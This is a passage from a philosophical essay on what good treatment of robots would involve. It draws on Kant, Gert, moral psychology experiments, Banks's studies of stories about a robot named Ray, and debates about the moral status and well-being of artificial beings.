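Galvin finds two kinds of latitude in Kant's later work. The duty to help doesn't require a particular act, so one person can volunteer at a hospital and another at a food bank. It also doesn't specify how much to help, since Kant wrote that it has "a latitude for doing more or less". But this latitude has limits. Galvin argues that a $5 check from Elon Musk to Oxfam would hardly count as beneficence.

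Pauline Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann read Kant more strictly. They hold that when someone has a chance to help, only another duty can excuse them, not a wish to stay on the sofa. They rely heavily on Kant's sentence saying that an imperfect duty permits us "only" to limit one maxim of duty by another, such as love of one's neighbor by love of one's parents. (A maxim is a principle that a person acts on.) Galvin takes the sentence to mean that someone who helps less on one occasion hasn't thereby abandoned the duty. The word "only" makes his reading a little strained. He has better support in Kant's remark that failing in an imperfect duty shows a lack of moral worth, not guilt, unless the person refuses on principle.

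The dispute over how to read Kant has limited relevance to robots. Timmermann accepts that a donor may choose between two equally effective charities, so both sides leave some freedom over which kind act to perform. If we owed kindness to a robot, we could not use either reading to decide whether to polish it or talk to it.

The philosopher Bernard Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, draws a similar line between moral rules and moral ideals. Five of his ten rules forbid directly causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure. The other five require people not to deceive or cheat, and to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty, meaning the duties of a job or other role. The ideals encourage people to prevent or relieve the same five harms. Gert says everyone agrees that the rules protect moral agents, but people disagree about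 whether they protect animals and fetuses. There would presumably be similar disagreement about robots.

Gert observes that a person can keep the rules all the time and toward everyone, even while asleep, but cannot follow the ideals while asleep or relieve everyone's pain. It therefore makes sense to punish serious and unjustified breaches of the rules, whereas punishing people for not following the ideals would make nearly everyone liable nearly all the time. In his view, someone who never follows any ideal is not morally good but need not be immoral. A passer-by who has never kicked or helped a robot would be in the same position with respect to robots.

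In *Comments on Bernard Gert. Gert's Common Morality*, Keulartz objects that Gert's account makes too much optional. If redress is only an ideal, nobody can expect people to repair the harm they have done. The people in Philadelphia who kicked over the delivery robot and then righted it lend slight support to Keulartz's objection, since they plausibly owed the operator that much. Some of the looseness in Gert's account may therefore come from how he classifies duties.

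The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* contrasts the rule's familiar positive form, "do unto others", with a negative form called the silver rule, which forbids doing to others what you would not want them to do to you. The positive form would have us give a robot whatever we would like ourselves, such as a vacation or a glass of wine. The silver rule is usually safer, because someone who wrongly assumes that a robot dislikes being hit only refrains from hitting it. But the silver rule can also forbid treatment that a robot needs. Few people would want a technician to open them up while they were awake, though a faulty robot may need exactly that.

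We could avoid projecting our own tastes by inverting the Golden Rule. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* quotes M.G. Singer's 1963 version: "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them". Peter Singer has pointed out that, taken literally, this implies perfect altruism. The inverted rule would work even worse for a robot with scripted replies, because whoever wrote the script could decide what the robot's owner ought to do. Gert thinks slogans like the Golden Rule are often misleading and are mainly useful for persuading people to be impartial when they are thinking of breaking a moral rule.

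### Experiments on "should" and "should not"

Proscriptive morality concerns what we should not do, and prescriptive morality concerns what we should do. In *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality*, Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp (2009) tested whether people think differently about the two. All seven studies used undergraduates. None involved robots, so they are evidence about good conduct in general.

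People do have positive norms. In one study, 88 students solved a maze and then wrote down what people should or should not do to be moral. After a plain maze, 59% of the statements were "shoulds", compared with 48% after a maze with the silhouette of an owl looming over a mouse. If a hint of danger shifts people toward prohibitions, a discussion of robots that starts with vandalism may do the same.

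In another study, 89 students completed up to ten sentences that began either "I should" or "I should not". They most often wrote that they should not lie, hurt others, cheat or steal, and that they should be honest, help others, be kind or considerate, and respect others. Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses scored the wording from 1 for the most concrete verbs to 4 for adjectives. The "should" answers averaged 2.56 and the "should not" answers 1.65 (p < 0.001). Adjectives made up 31% of the "should" answers and 9% of the "should not" answers.

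A rule can be worded concretely and still leave unclear which acts it covers. "Cheat" is a verb and "honest" is an adjective, but people may not agree more about which acts are cheating than about which are honest. Still, knowing not to steal gives someone more guidance than knowing only to be considerate.

Two further studies suggest that people take doing good about as seriously as avoiding bad behavior. In the first, 72 students rated 28 verbs and adjectives. Half described good things to do and half bad things to avoid, with equal numbers of verbs and adjectives in each half. On a nine-point scale, the students felt about as strongly that people should do the good things (7.38) as that they should not do the bad ones (7.45). But they considered the good things more a matter of personal preference (6.52, versus 6.09 for the bad things).

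The other study gave 173 students short scenes instead of general words. In one, Mary could give a homeless man the $2 that a night in a shelter costs. In another, Sarah, who was already in debt, was thinking of buying an expensive television. The students again felt about as strongly about the good acts (6.83) as the bad ones (6.94), and again considered the good acts more a matter of preference (6.85, against 6.17, p < 0.001). The difference in strength wasn't significant. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3 points, so any real difference was probably smaller than the 0.68-point difference in preference.

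The students thought it was largely up to Mary whether to give $2 to the man on the street, even though the act was very specific. So an exact description doesn't remove latitude. A manufacturer could publish a precise guide to treating its robots kindly, and people might still regard following it as optional. However, the good and bad scenes weren't matched pairs, so part of the difference in how students judged them could come from the particular examples. The bad acts included painting a house bright pink and purple, which may be why students considered even those fairly optional.

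The students also judged people in the scenes more strongly for what they did than for what they didn't do. One group of 179 students disapproved more of doing something bad than of failing to do something good (3.55 against 4.36, where lower numbers mean stronger disapproval). Another group of 178 rated people who did something good as more moral than those who refrained from something bad (6.76 against 5.36).

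People who resisted a temptation got more credit (5.63) than people who didn't want to do the bad thing (5.27), but good deeds earned about the same credit whether people acted from duty (6.84) or desire (6.94). When 77 students had to choose which motive made an act more moral, they picked duty 74% of the time for restraint but only 44% for good deeds. If people judged conduct toward robots the same way, someone who rights a fallen robot because they feel like it would get about as much credit as someone who does it reluctantly.

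It is less clear whether people obey prohibitions more reliably than instructions to act. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues cite research by Grazyna Kochanska's group, in which children between 14 and 45 months old complied better when told not to play with an attractive toy than when told to tidy up. *Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that existing research hasn't settled the question for moral norms. It addresses the question with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, using observed behavior rather than self-reports.

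### Weak praise and disagreement

People who praise an act only faintly don't necessarily disagree about it. As an invented example, suppose that six judges rate three acts toward a robot from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

| Act | Invented ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking the robot | −3, −3, −2, −3, −2, −3 | −2.67 | 0.47 |
| Giving it a day without tasks | +3, 0, −1, +2, 0, +2 | +1.00 | 1.41 |
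| Thanking it | +1, +1, 0, +1, 0, +1 | +0.67 | 0.47 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean. For the day without tasks, the ratings add up to 6, so the mean is 1. The individual ratings differ from that mean by 2, −1, −2, 1, −1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 12, which divided by six judges is 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. (If we treated the judges as a sample from a larger group, we would divide by five, which gives 1.55 for the day without tasks and 0.52 for the other two acts.)

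The judges praise thanking only weakly, but they agree about it exactly as closely as they do about kicking. The day without tasks has a higher mean than thanking and three times the spread. One judge thinks it excellent, two see nothing in it, and one thinks it slightly bad, perhaps because customers would go hungry. More judges see something good in thanking than in the day off, so the day off's higher mean does not make it the more widely accepted kindness.

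The scale may exaggerate the agreement about kicking, because its lowest rating is −3. A judge who thinks kicking is monstrous has to give the same rating as one who thinks it is only very bad. The ratings for thanking cluster near the middle of the scale, even though judges could have gone higher or lower.

These numbers also don't measure specification, because the judges rated acts that had already been described. To measure it, we could describe twenty acts to the judges, ask which ones count as giving a robot rest, and see how often they agree. They might all agree that a day without tasks counts as rest and still give it the scattered ratings in the table.

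### Objections to the difference

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that we can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, and he infers that acting badly is easy and acting well is difficult. If this holds for our treatment of robots, the one good way to treat them may be hard to find, even though its definition ought to be shorter than a definition of the endlessly many bad ways. Bad treatment can still be easy to recognize, just as anyone can see that an arrow in the grass has missed the center of the target.

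He also thought that the right amount of something depends on the person. His example is that a trainer wouldn't prescribe the same quantity of food for the wrestler Milo as for a beginner. The trainer can find out what Milo needs by watching him eat and wrestle, and we lack this kind of information about robots. The objection does force a concession, though. Nobody could list all the ways to mistreat a robot, so the claim can only be that we recognize many particular wrongs more readily than we can describe good treatment. (Anyone who accepts Kant's latitude will also doubt that there is only one way to succeed, since the hospital volunteer and the food bank volunteer both do.)

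Some positive norms are clear. Two judges would find little to disagree about in applying "set a toppled delivery robot back on its wheels" or "charge the battery before it runs out," and a maintenance manual contains pages of such instructions. Norms about rescuing people can be just as clear. In Kleingeld's example, as Galvin reports it, a student should put aside her exam preparation to help an injured hiker. Maintenance may even be strictly required, since a technician who skips it breaks Gert's rule about doing one's duty.

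Each of these cases has a known fault and a known condition to restore. The hiker needs to get out of the woods, and the manual describes what a working robot is like. Once the robot is upright, charged and in good repair, the manual can't further help someone who wants to treat it well. The claim therefore applies only to positive norms for conduct beyond repair and rescue.

Prohibitions can also be vague. "Do not exploit a robot" and "do not disrespect a robot" are no more exact than "be considerate". A robot that works twenty hours a day without pay might be exploited, or it might just be a reliable machine. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, so we would have to know what a fair arrangement with a robot would be, which is already a question about good treatment. Even Gert's list includes "Do not deprive of pleasure", which nobody could apply to a robot without knowing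 what, if anything, pleases it.

How easily we can apply a norm to a robot depends less on whether it begins with "do" or "do not" than on what we have to know to apply it. We can recognize a kick without knowing what is good for the robot, but to recognize exploitation or a favor, we need to know something about that. Many familiar prohibitions, like the ban on kicking, can be applied without this knowledge, so prohibitions as a group look clearer than they are.

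Rewording a positive duty as a ban doesn't make it less vague. "Take care of your robot" can become "do not neglect your robot", and Gert himself treats "do your duty" as equivalent to "do not neglect your duty", but we can't tell whether someone has neglected a robot until we know what care it required. A critic could also argue from such rewordings that good and bad treatment differ only in wording, but some norms are hard to convert. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues ask what the positive form of "do not steal" would be, or the negative form of "volunteer your time". In their own list, they settled for "be trustworthy" as the positive partner for "steal".

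Gert thinks people can keep all of the moral rules while asleep. This idea can help us detect when a rule worded as a prohibition requires action. A sleeping person keeps the rule against kicking robots, but a night attendant who sleeps through a robot's battery alarm breaks the rule against neglect. The second case is awkward for Gert, who includes "do not neglect your duty" among the rules, but it supports treating neglect as a failure to do something, however we phrase the rule.

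The rewording does have a practical advantage, because a ban on neglect sets a minimum, and we can often specify a minimum without knowing what would be best. An owner who lets a battery leak into a robot's casing has clearly neglected the robot. Charging it on time is enough to comply with the ban, which doesn't settle whether the owner should also keep the robot company.

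## What people count as good and bad treatment of a robot

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, the communication researcher Jaime Banks (2021) asked 442 people in the United States for short stories about humans treating a robot morally or immorally. They supplied plenty of both, which suggests that people have some idea of what treating a robot well involves. But many of the kindnesses they described would make more sense for a person than for a robot, and some look a lot like the cruelties in other people's stories.

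### The six moral foundations

Banks based her prompts on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong by intuitions that respond to several separate concerns, called foundations. Care is a response to others' pain and pleasure, and its violation is harm. Fairness covers justice and equal chances, and its violation is cheating. Loyalty holds families, teams and nations together, and betrayal breaks it. Authority is deference to superiors, institutions and traditions, and its violation is subversion. Purity is the avoidance of physical or moral contamination, and its violation is degradation. Liberty, a later candidate for a sixth foundation, is the rejection of domination, and its violation is oppression.

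The theory describes what people moralize and leaves open whether they are right to. It is useful for research on robots because each foundation has a good side as well as a bad one. Yang and colleagues based their questionnaire on the same theory, but their viewers saw only videos of abuse. Someone who works through all six pairs also has to consider what it would mean to be loyal to a robot or to keep one pure, though purity is an odd idea to apply to something without a living body.

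### Stories about a robot named Ray

Each of Banks's participants watched a video of one of three robots. The first had a human shape and a woman's face projected onto its head, the second looked like a six-legged spider, and the third was a stationary machine with one eye. All three introduced themselves as Ray and gave the same speech in the same female voice. Ray said it was like humans in some ways and unlike them in others, and that it looked for special and interesting things when it went out into the world.

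Participants then received prompts for three of the six foundations, chosen at random, with either the good or the bad version of each. The good version of the care prompt, for example, asked what it would look like for a human to treat Ray "with kindness and gentleness" for its physical, mental or emotional well-being. Participants answered each prompt with a story of three to five sentences, which produced about 1,326 stories, or roughly 110 for each of the 12 prompts. Few participants knew social robots first-hand, and they rated their experience at 1.95 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

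Banks went through the stories one prompt at a time, noted each human action or attitude toward Ray, and grouped similar ones into themes. The table lists her themes and how often each came up. One story could contribute several mentions, which is why "engage" has a count of 126.

| Foundation | Themes in the good version (mentions) | Themes in the bad version (mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Engage (126), affirm (92), guard (75) | Attack physically (131), attack verbally (54), objectify (51) |
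| Fairness / unfairness | Humanize (84), elevate (48), redress (34) | Separate (108), compromise (76), delete (44) |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Bond (106), protect (91), serve (77) | Exploit (73), deceive (62), discard (45) |
| Authority / subversion | Acquiesce (99), venerate (91), petition (53) | Resist (41), invalidate (29), reject (24) |
| Purity / degradation | Preserve (123), manage (101), curate (36) | Injure (68), corrupt (53), manipulate (29) |
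| Liberty / oppression | Cultivate (97), cede (45), construct (32) | Restrict (66), diminish (35), force (32) |

The label "engage" covers anything from a smile and a polite question to a close relationship. "Affirm" means acknowledging that Ray is someone, as in a story where a child spends the day building small piles of rocks and is delighted that Ray finds them beautiful. "Compromise" means putting Ray's safety or resources at risk, as when Ray is charging at an open power outlet and a man tells Ray to beat it and plugs in his phone. "Delete" means treating Ray as if it didn't count. For example, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks if they mean three.

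The robot's shape seems to have made little difference to the stories. In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks (2025) reanalyzed them, now counting 465 writers, and compared the three robots across all 36 themes. Only two themes clearly differed, both about liberty. People were most likely to write about giving a robot space when it was spider-shaped, which Banks suspects was more about avoiding a spider than respecting its freedom. They were most likely to imagine engineers designing freedom into a robot when it was humanlike.

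### Treating Ray as a person or as a thing

Banks concludes that people imagine moral treatment of a robot by applying norms for humans, and immoral treatment by rejecting those norms or applying norms for machines. Many of the stories fit this conclusion. In the good ones, people invite Ray along, ask how it is, befriend it and defend its rights. In the bad ones, they tell Ray that it is just a robot, call it "can opener", or take parts off it and sell them for scrap. Selling parts of a broken toaster for scrap isn't wrong, so the writer of the last story apparently thought it was wrong to treat Ray like a toaster.

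The prompts may have produced some of this pattern. In the fairness prompt, Banks explained that fairness could mean treating Ray equally or giving it the same rights and opportunities as others, which may explain why "humanize" was the most common theme in the answers. The oppression prompt mentioned enslaving Ray. People asked to define fair treatment of a robot in their own words might have written about something else.

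Physical attack also fits the conclusion poorly, although it is the most frequently mentioned theme. Smashing machines is not part of any norm for treating them, and a person who smashes Ray treats it worse than a competent mechanic treats a lathe. We could still say the attacker rejects a norm for treating humans, but so does anyone who attacks a human. Banks acknowledges that many of the themes, including attacking, guarding and deceiving, would apply just as easily to people. She also notes that some good treatment, such as designing Ray to be free, depends on it being a machine.

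If Banks is broadly right, people who set out to treat a robot well mostly start from the human-human standard and take on its problems. A few writers adapted the standard to a robot's needs. One would give Ray a squirt of oil as one gives a dog a treat, and another thought it unfair to treat Ray in a way that violated its warranty. Banks compares violating the warranty to violating a person's right to healthcare, since both guarantee the repair of a damaged body. This comparison comes close to borrowing a norm by asking what need it serves, but the company that issues a warranty owes the repair to the robot's owner, not to the robot.

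### The same act in good stories and bad ones

Several acts appear on both sides of Banks's table. For example, people in the purity stories keep Ray safe by taking it home or putting it in a box or some secret place, because "being anywhere in the world would contaminate Ray", while people in the oppression stories shut Ray in a box, room or cage. We could sort the stories by motive, since the jailers want control and the protectors want to keep Ray from harm, but the two may be hard to tell apart from inside the box. Whether the protectors are doing Ray any good depends on whether it is better off safe or out looking for interesting things, and we can't tell which from the stories.

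Benefiting from Ray is another such act. Under authority, people show respect by asking Ray for advice and relying on its expertise, sometimes until they depend on it. Under betrayal, they exploit Ray by using it as a tool for their own ends. Among humans, we can usually tell consulting an expert from exploiting one by checking whether the expert agreed to help and got something in return. It is unclear whether Ray could refuse to give advice, or what it could get in return.

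There are other overlaps:

- To keep Ray pure, people limit it to wholesome material such as the Hallmark Channel and shield it from books about murder. In the stories about unfairness and oppression, people wrong Ray by cutting it off from information and experience.
- People respect Ray's liberty by leaving it alone, sometimes to the point of not interacting with it at all. Elsewhere, ignoring Ray is a way of betraying it.
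- Some people free Ray by altering its software. Others degrade it by reprogramming it to do something its designers never intended, which is presumably also true of the robot that someone has freed.
- Being fair to Ray can mean treating it like anyone else on the street, or giving it preference over humans.

The stories are most consistent about damage and maintenance. Hitting or breaking Ray comes up under the bad themes of harm, unfairness, subversion and degradation, and under none of the good themes. Cleaning and repairing Ray similarly come up under the good themes of care, loyalty and purity.

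The overlaps are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because no participant judged anyone else's story. A person who wrote about protecting Ray in a box might well condemn someone who imprisoned Ray in another story. Participants also didn't have to approve of what they described. The purity prompt asked what it would look like for a human to keep Ray clean, innocent or uncontaminated, not whether anyone should. The people who wrote about welcoming robot overlords were answering a question about authority and may not have wanted such rulers. Banks classes this conduct as moral because it upholds a foundation of the theory, so the good side of her table partly reflects what the theory counts as good.

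### What the counts can't measure

We can't tell from this study whether good treatment is more varied than bad treatment, and so harder to define. Banks extracted three themes for every prompt, so the table has 18 themes on each side because of her method. She also says that she did not aim to compare the prompts.

The other numbers don't show whether good or bad treatment is more varied either. The good themes add up to 1,410 mentions and the bad ones to 1,021, but a long story can mention similar things many times. Banks splits the themes further, into 55 smaller kinds of good conduct and 62 of bad. By that measure, bad treatment would be slightly more varied, but the result depends on how finely one researcher chose to divide each theme. The good and bad prompts were also not equally easy to answer. For instance, subverting Ray's authority makes sense only if Ray has some, and a number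 of participants refused to accept that it did.

To measure variety, researchers would need equal numbers of good and bad stories and several coders who divide them by the same rules without seeing the prompts. To measure specification, they could ask new readers to sort the bare acts into good, bad and neither. If the earlier argument is right, readers should agree about a kick and a repair and disagree about the box.

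The study also doesn't show how many people think a robot can be treated well at all, because Banks left out replies that totally rejected a prompt's premise. Excluding these skeptics makes sense when the aim is to learn what people can imagine. People can also imagine a robot suffering without believing that it does. In a later experiment, *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), Banks had 422 people rate whether the humanlike Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. Nearly all the average ratings fell below the midpoint. Banks collected the stories for the earlier study in late 2020, before ChatGPT, so people might write rather different ones today.

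### Scales of moral concern

In *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, Banks and Bowman (2023) used the same six foundations to develop a questionnaire that measures how much moral concern people have for robots. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists its 18 items, three for each foundation. Every item begins "This robot should", and people rate whether a robot should, for example, be engaged in conversation, treated as an equal, respected, obeyed or freed from control by others.

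All 18 items concern something a robot should have, be allowed or be protected from. None is about how wrong it would be to hit the robot, insult it or lock it up. Someone who thinks that kicking a robot is vile but that nobody owes it conversation, respect or freedom would score low, much like someone who sees nothing wrong with kicking it.

The items also don't establish whether people know what good treatment consists of, since "respected" is as vague as "considerate". Some of the items conflict. It would be hard to obey a robot while treating it as an equal, or to free it from others' control while allowing it only wholesome information. These conflicts aren't a statistical flaw, because the scale treats the six foundations as separate factors and a person can score high on one and low on another. But a robot's owner couldn't use a perfect score on all six as a guide to conduct.

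Banks and Bowman also found that people's views on what robots deserve in general are distinct from their views on what a robot deserves in a particular situation. A person might reject equal rights for robots and still think that a robot stuck in a snowbank should get help. Researchers who survey people only about robots in general would miss this distinction.

Other instruments divide up moral concern differently. *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (2019) presents a scale that measures whether people think a robot has moral standing, deserves care and merits protection. In an online survey of 200 people, the scores predicted how willing people said they were to act helpfully. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) found that eight measures from earlier research reduced to three dimensions, including one for seeing a mind in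 an AI and another for giving it practical consideration. A single score could therefore hide a difference between people who think AIs have feelings and people who want something done for AIs. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2025) describes a 30-item scale that includes rights robots should have, but supporting a right doesn't specify how people should treat a robot from day to day.

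The newest studies still don't establish what people count as good treatment of a robot. Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper is about mistreatment, and *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests how people evaluate virtuous and vicious conduct. A survey that filled this gap would ask the same people to describe good and bad treatment of the same robot in their own words, without defining either for them.

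### An experiment that asked only about harm

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,163 people in the United States saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. This is a narrower question than the one in the title about caring. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the AI's body, intelligence and cooperativeness. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices when several vary at once.

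The largest effects came from moral judgment and emotion expression. Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgments "to a great extent" than one that did so "not at all". For expressing emotions, the difference was 22.1 points. A humanlike body added 15.9 points compared with no body, while a robotlike body added only 6.6. Being very cooperative added 17.6 points and trying hard to avoid damage added 12.2, even though avoiding damage looks like better evidence that an AI can suffer. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AIs threatening and grant them moral consideration only if the AIs seem well disposed toward humans.

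These are relative judgments. Participants had to pick one AI from every pair, so a person who sees nothing wrong with harming any AI would still have made 13 choices. (The researchers asked separately whether harming one could ever be wrong.)

Ladak and colleagues measured moral consideration with a single question about harm, which they list as a limitation because moral consideration may have other aspects, such as rights. When they asked 20 more people what they understood by "harm", most included psychological as well as physical damage. That makes the question a better measure of harm, but it still doesn't measure good treatment. We can't assume that the features that make people object to harming an AI would also make them treat it kindly. People might object strongly to tormenting a robot that expresses emotions and still see no reason to keep it company.

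The conjoint experiment therefore covers only harm, while Banks and Bowman's scale covers only what a robot should have or be protected from. We can't combine them to fill the gaps, because choices between two imaginary AIs and ratings of one robot are not on a common scale.

### Seeing a mind in a robot one helps

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested whether helping a robot makes people see more of a mind in it, as Küster and Swiderska found that intentional harm does. Tanibe and colleagues expected help to make the robot seem capable of pleasure, just as cruelty makes it seem capable of pain.

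The 129 participants, mostly young acquaintances of the Japanese research team, read a story about HK-12, a relative's humanlike housework robot. In the story, they find it moving its hands and arms meaninglessly, with the housework undone. In one version, the participant worries about HK-12 and repairs it with a screwdriver. In another, the participant just moves it to the next room. In two further versions, the relative repairs or moves the robot while the participant looks on.

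People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). The repair made no detectable difference to ratings when people imagined watching a relative do it (p = 0.872). A direct test confirmed that the effect of helping depended on who helped (p = 0.035). People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves were also more reluctant to throw it away than those who imagined moving it. Every group was highly reluctant to hit it with a bat, perhaps because few people want to hit anything with a bat.

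Ladak and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that people see more capacity for experience in a damaged robot when they observe someone helping it, but the experiment found this effect only in people who imagined helping the robot themselves. Tanibe and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who only observed someone harming a robot attributed more capacity for pain to it. If both results hold up, bystanders can recognize a harmed robot as a victim more easily than they can recognize a helped robot as a beneficiary. But the experiments used different stories, and Tanibe and colleagues suspect that a few written lines about a relative's good deed were not vivid enough to have much effect.

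It is also unclear whether the participants had HK-12's benefit or the relative's in mind when they rated the repair as better than the move (5.36 against 4.16 on a seven-point scale). HK-12 is precious to the relative and the housework was piling up, so repairing the robot would be a good deed toward the relative even if HK-12 felt nothing. The results might not extend to kindness beyond repair, such as giving a working robot a day off.

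The helpers knew no more about HK-12's inner life than the observers did. Both groups had read about the same fault and the same screwdriver, and the only difference was who held the screwdriver. If real kindness has the same effect as imagined kindness, people who are regularly kind to robots may become more confident that robots enjoy it without getting any new evidence that they do.

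## What a robot with moral status would be owed

Suppose a housework robot like HK-12 could suffer and enjoy things, so that people had duties to it for its own sake. Hitting it with a bat for fun would then wrong the robot itself. But its owners could be sure of its moral status without knowing what is good for it, so they might not know whether they should also give it Sundays off or let it keep its old memories.

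### From moral status to conduct

DeGrazia holds that our obligations to a being with moral status are based on its interests. To decide how to act, we have to know what those interests are, which acts further them or set them back, and how much they weigh against the interests of others.

These steps are easy to apply to a canary, one of DeGrazia's examples. Canaries are sentient, so they have moral status. Flying is among their most important interests, and a cage restricts it. An owner's wish for something pretty in the living room is trivial by comparison, so it doesn't justify the cage.

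We could know that a robot has moral status and still not know how we should treat it. If we learned that delivery robots were sentient, we would know that they mattered for their own sake, but we couldn't say whether the depot where they spend the night was more like a cage or a bedroom. A goldfish and a canary may well have the same moral status, but they need different living conditions.

How much a robot's interests should count would depend partly on what kind of mind it had. In DeGrazia's view, a sentient robot that also thought of its existence as a kind of story, with a past and a future, would plausibly have rights, so it would be wrong to end its existence just to produce slightly more happiness overall. Speaking about itself unprompted, or asking about the purpose of its existence, would be evidence of this kind of self-awareness.

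Some robots might also be autonomous. For DeGrazia, this means they could act intentionally, with enough understanding, sufficiently free of control by others, and in light of their own values. An autonomous robot would have a right to refuse to take part in research or to decline the robot equivalent of medical treatment. Autonomy would make good treatment easier in one respect, since we could let the robot decide what was good for it. But DeGrazia compares self-aware robots that lack autonomy to elementary school children, whose caretakers may overrule them for their own good. To overrule such a robot for its own good, a caretaker would have to know what was good for it.

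DeGrazia would have us look after the basic needs of dependent robots, which are the conditions for their physical integrity, their functioning and "a decent experiential welfare". He thinks this duty would matter even more if the robots worked for our benefit. A maintenance manual covers the first two needs, but nobody yet knows enough to write instructions for the third.

### Which robots would have moral status

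*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 books, papers and other items and found that they most often based moral status on sentience or consciousness. Other writers proposed autonomy, rationality, dignity or virtue, and some looked at how people relate to an entity instead of at its properties. The basis also affects how we should treat a robot, because it is often our first clue to the robot's interests. If a robot has moral status because it can suffer, we know at least that we should spare it suffering. If it has moral status because it is rational, we should presumably respect its reasoning, but we don't yet know whether being hit bothers it.

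DeGrazia thinks that all and only sentient beings have moral status, and he counts emotions as well as sensations as forms of sentience. He imagines a robot that has no sensory feelings but cares about getting a child named Junior to school on time, and is annoyed that they are late for the second time this week. It would be easy to do this robot a favor, for instance by finding Junior's shoes, because DeGrazia has specified what the robot cares about.

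The philosopher Frances Kamm asked DeGrazia to imagine angel-like beings that are conscious and prefer to act on their moral values, but never have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Stopping them would seem to set back an interest of theirs. DeGrazia answers that if the angels mind being stopped, they are sentient, and if they are completely indifferent, nothing can hurt them. In the second half of this answer, he assumes that thwarting a being's aims can't be bad for it unless it feels bad, which many philosophers deny. DeGrazia holds his view tentatively and suggests that unconvinced readers extend moral status to conscious beings that have values but no feelings.

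In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) try to avoid the dispute about the basis of moral status. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Their second is that some AIs could have no such difference from humans. It follows that some AIs could deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do.

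They also reach this conclusion in small steps. If a surgeon replaced a bit of a patient's brain with an artificial part that contributed exactly the same to the patient's mind, the patient would keep all their rights. After enough such operations, the patient would be wholly artificial and still have the same rights. The argument assumes that consciousness would survive the replacements, which a skeptic about machine consciousness would deny.

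The wholly artificial person would be easy to treat well, because they would have a human mind and would presumably miss their friends as other people do. But the conclusion is only about how much consideration an AI could deserve. An AI could deserve as much as we do without sharing any of our tastes, and the standard for how humans treat each other would then be a poor guide to pleasing it.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends ethical behaviorism, his rule that a robot that behaves like a being with moral status should be treated as having that status. He accepts that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, but argues that behavior has to be enough evidence because we can't observe sentience directly, even in each other. He would have us treat a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts just like a human but has no experiences, as an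 ordinary person, because nobody could tell the difference. He also thinks that behaving like a chicken or a mouse may be enough, and that robots may soon do so if they don't already.

In reply, Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, asks what best explains the behavior. When a real dog screams and shrinks away from a kick, the best explanation is that it is in pain. When a robot dog does the same, a better explanation is that its designers made it act that way. Making it feel pain as well would have complicated their work without improving how it functions, and nobody currently knows how to do it. Smids concludes that we should use all the evidence, including how a robot came about and whether it has anything like a dog's nerves.

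Danaher can account for some of this, because he counts brain activity and other observable inner workings as behavior. But the designers' intentions aren't part of the robot's behavior, and Smids seems right that they matter. Smids's argument is less decisive for a robot whose pain behavior nobody designed, though if the robot learned that behavior from human examples, imitation could explain it without pain.

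Smids also imagines a robot animal that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail at kind words. No real animal behaves like this, so Danaher's comparison would give it no moral status, even if it had the same inner workings as a robot dog that qualified. The comparison would be an even worse guide to treating the robot kindly, because even if it were sentient, we couldn't tell from its behavior whether it would like a hamster wheel, a savanna or a walk in the park. Smids notes that even if we owed a robot dog the same consideration as a real one, the appropriate ways to show it would differ.

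### Why pain is the easy case

Theories of well-being describe what makes a life go well or badly for the being living it. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. On objective-list theories, things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a being even if it neither enjoys nor wants them.

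Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories all normally imply that pain is bad for whoever feels it. Hedonists think pain is bad in itself, a being in pain usually wants it to stop, and any plausible objective list includes suffering among the bad things. So if we find out that a robot can feel pain, we shouldn't hurt it without a good reason, whichever theory is right. We would still have to find out what hurts it, since a robot might feel nothing when someone kicks it and be in agony whenever it charges.

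A robot's capacity for pleasure would also give us a direct reason to please it, since the theories normally agree that pleasure is good. But this reason is harder to act on, because we would first have to know what the robot likes.

The theories also disagree about whether pleasure is enough for a robot to live well. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that designers might be able to set an AI's default level of happiness. A simple hedonist would set it to the maximum and have little else to do for the robot. An objective-list theorist would think a robot in constant bliss with nothing to do was missing a great deal. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention meaningful work, fulfilling relationships and creative achievement among the goods that designers could make more or less likely.

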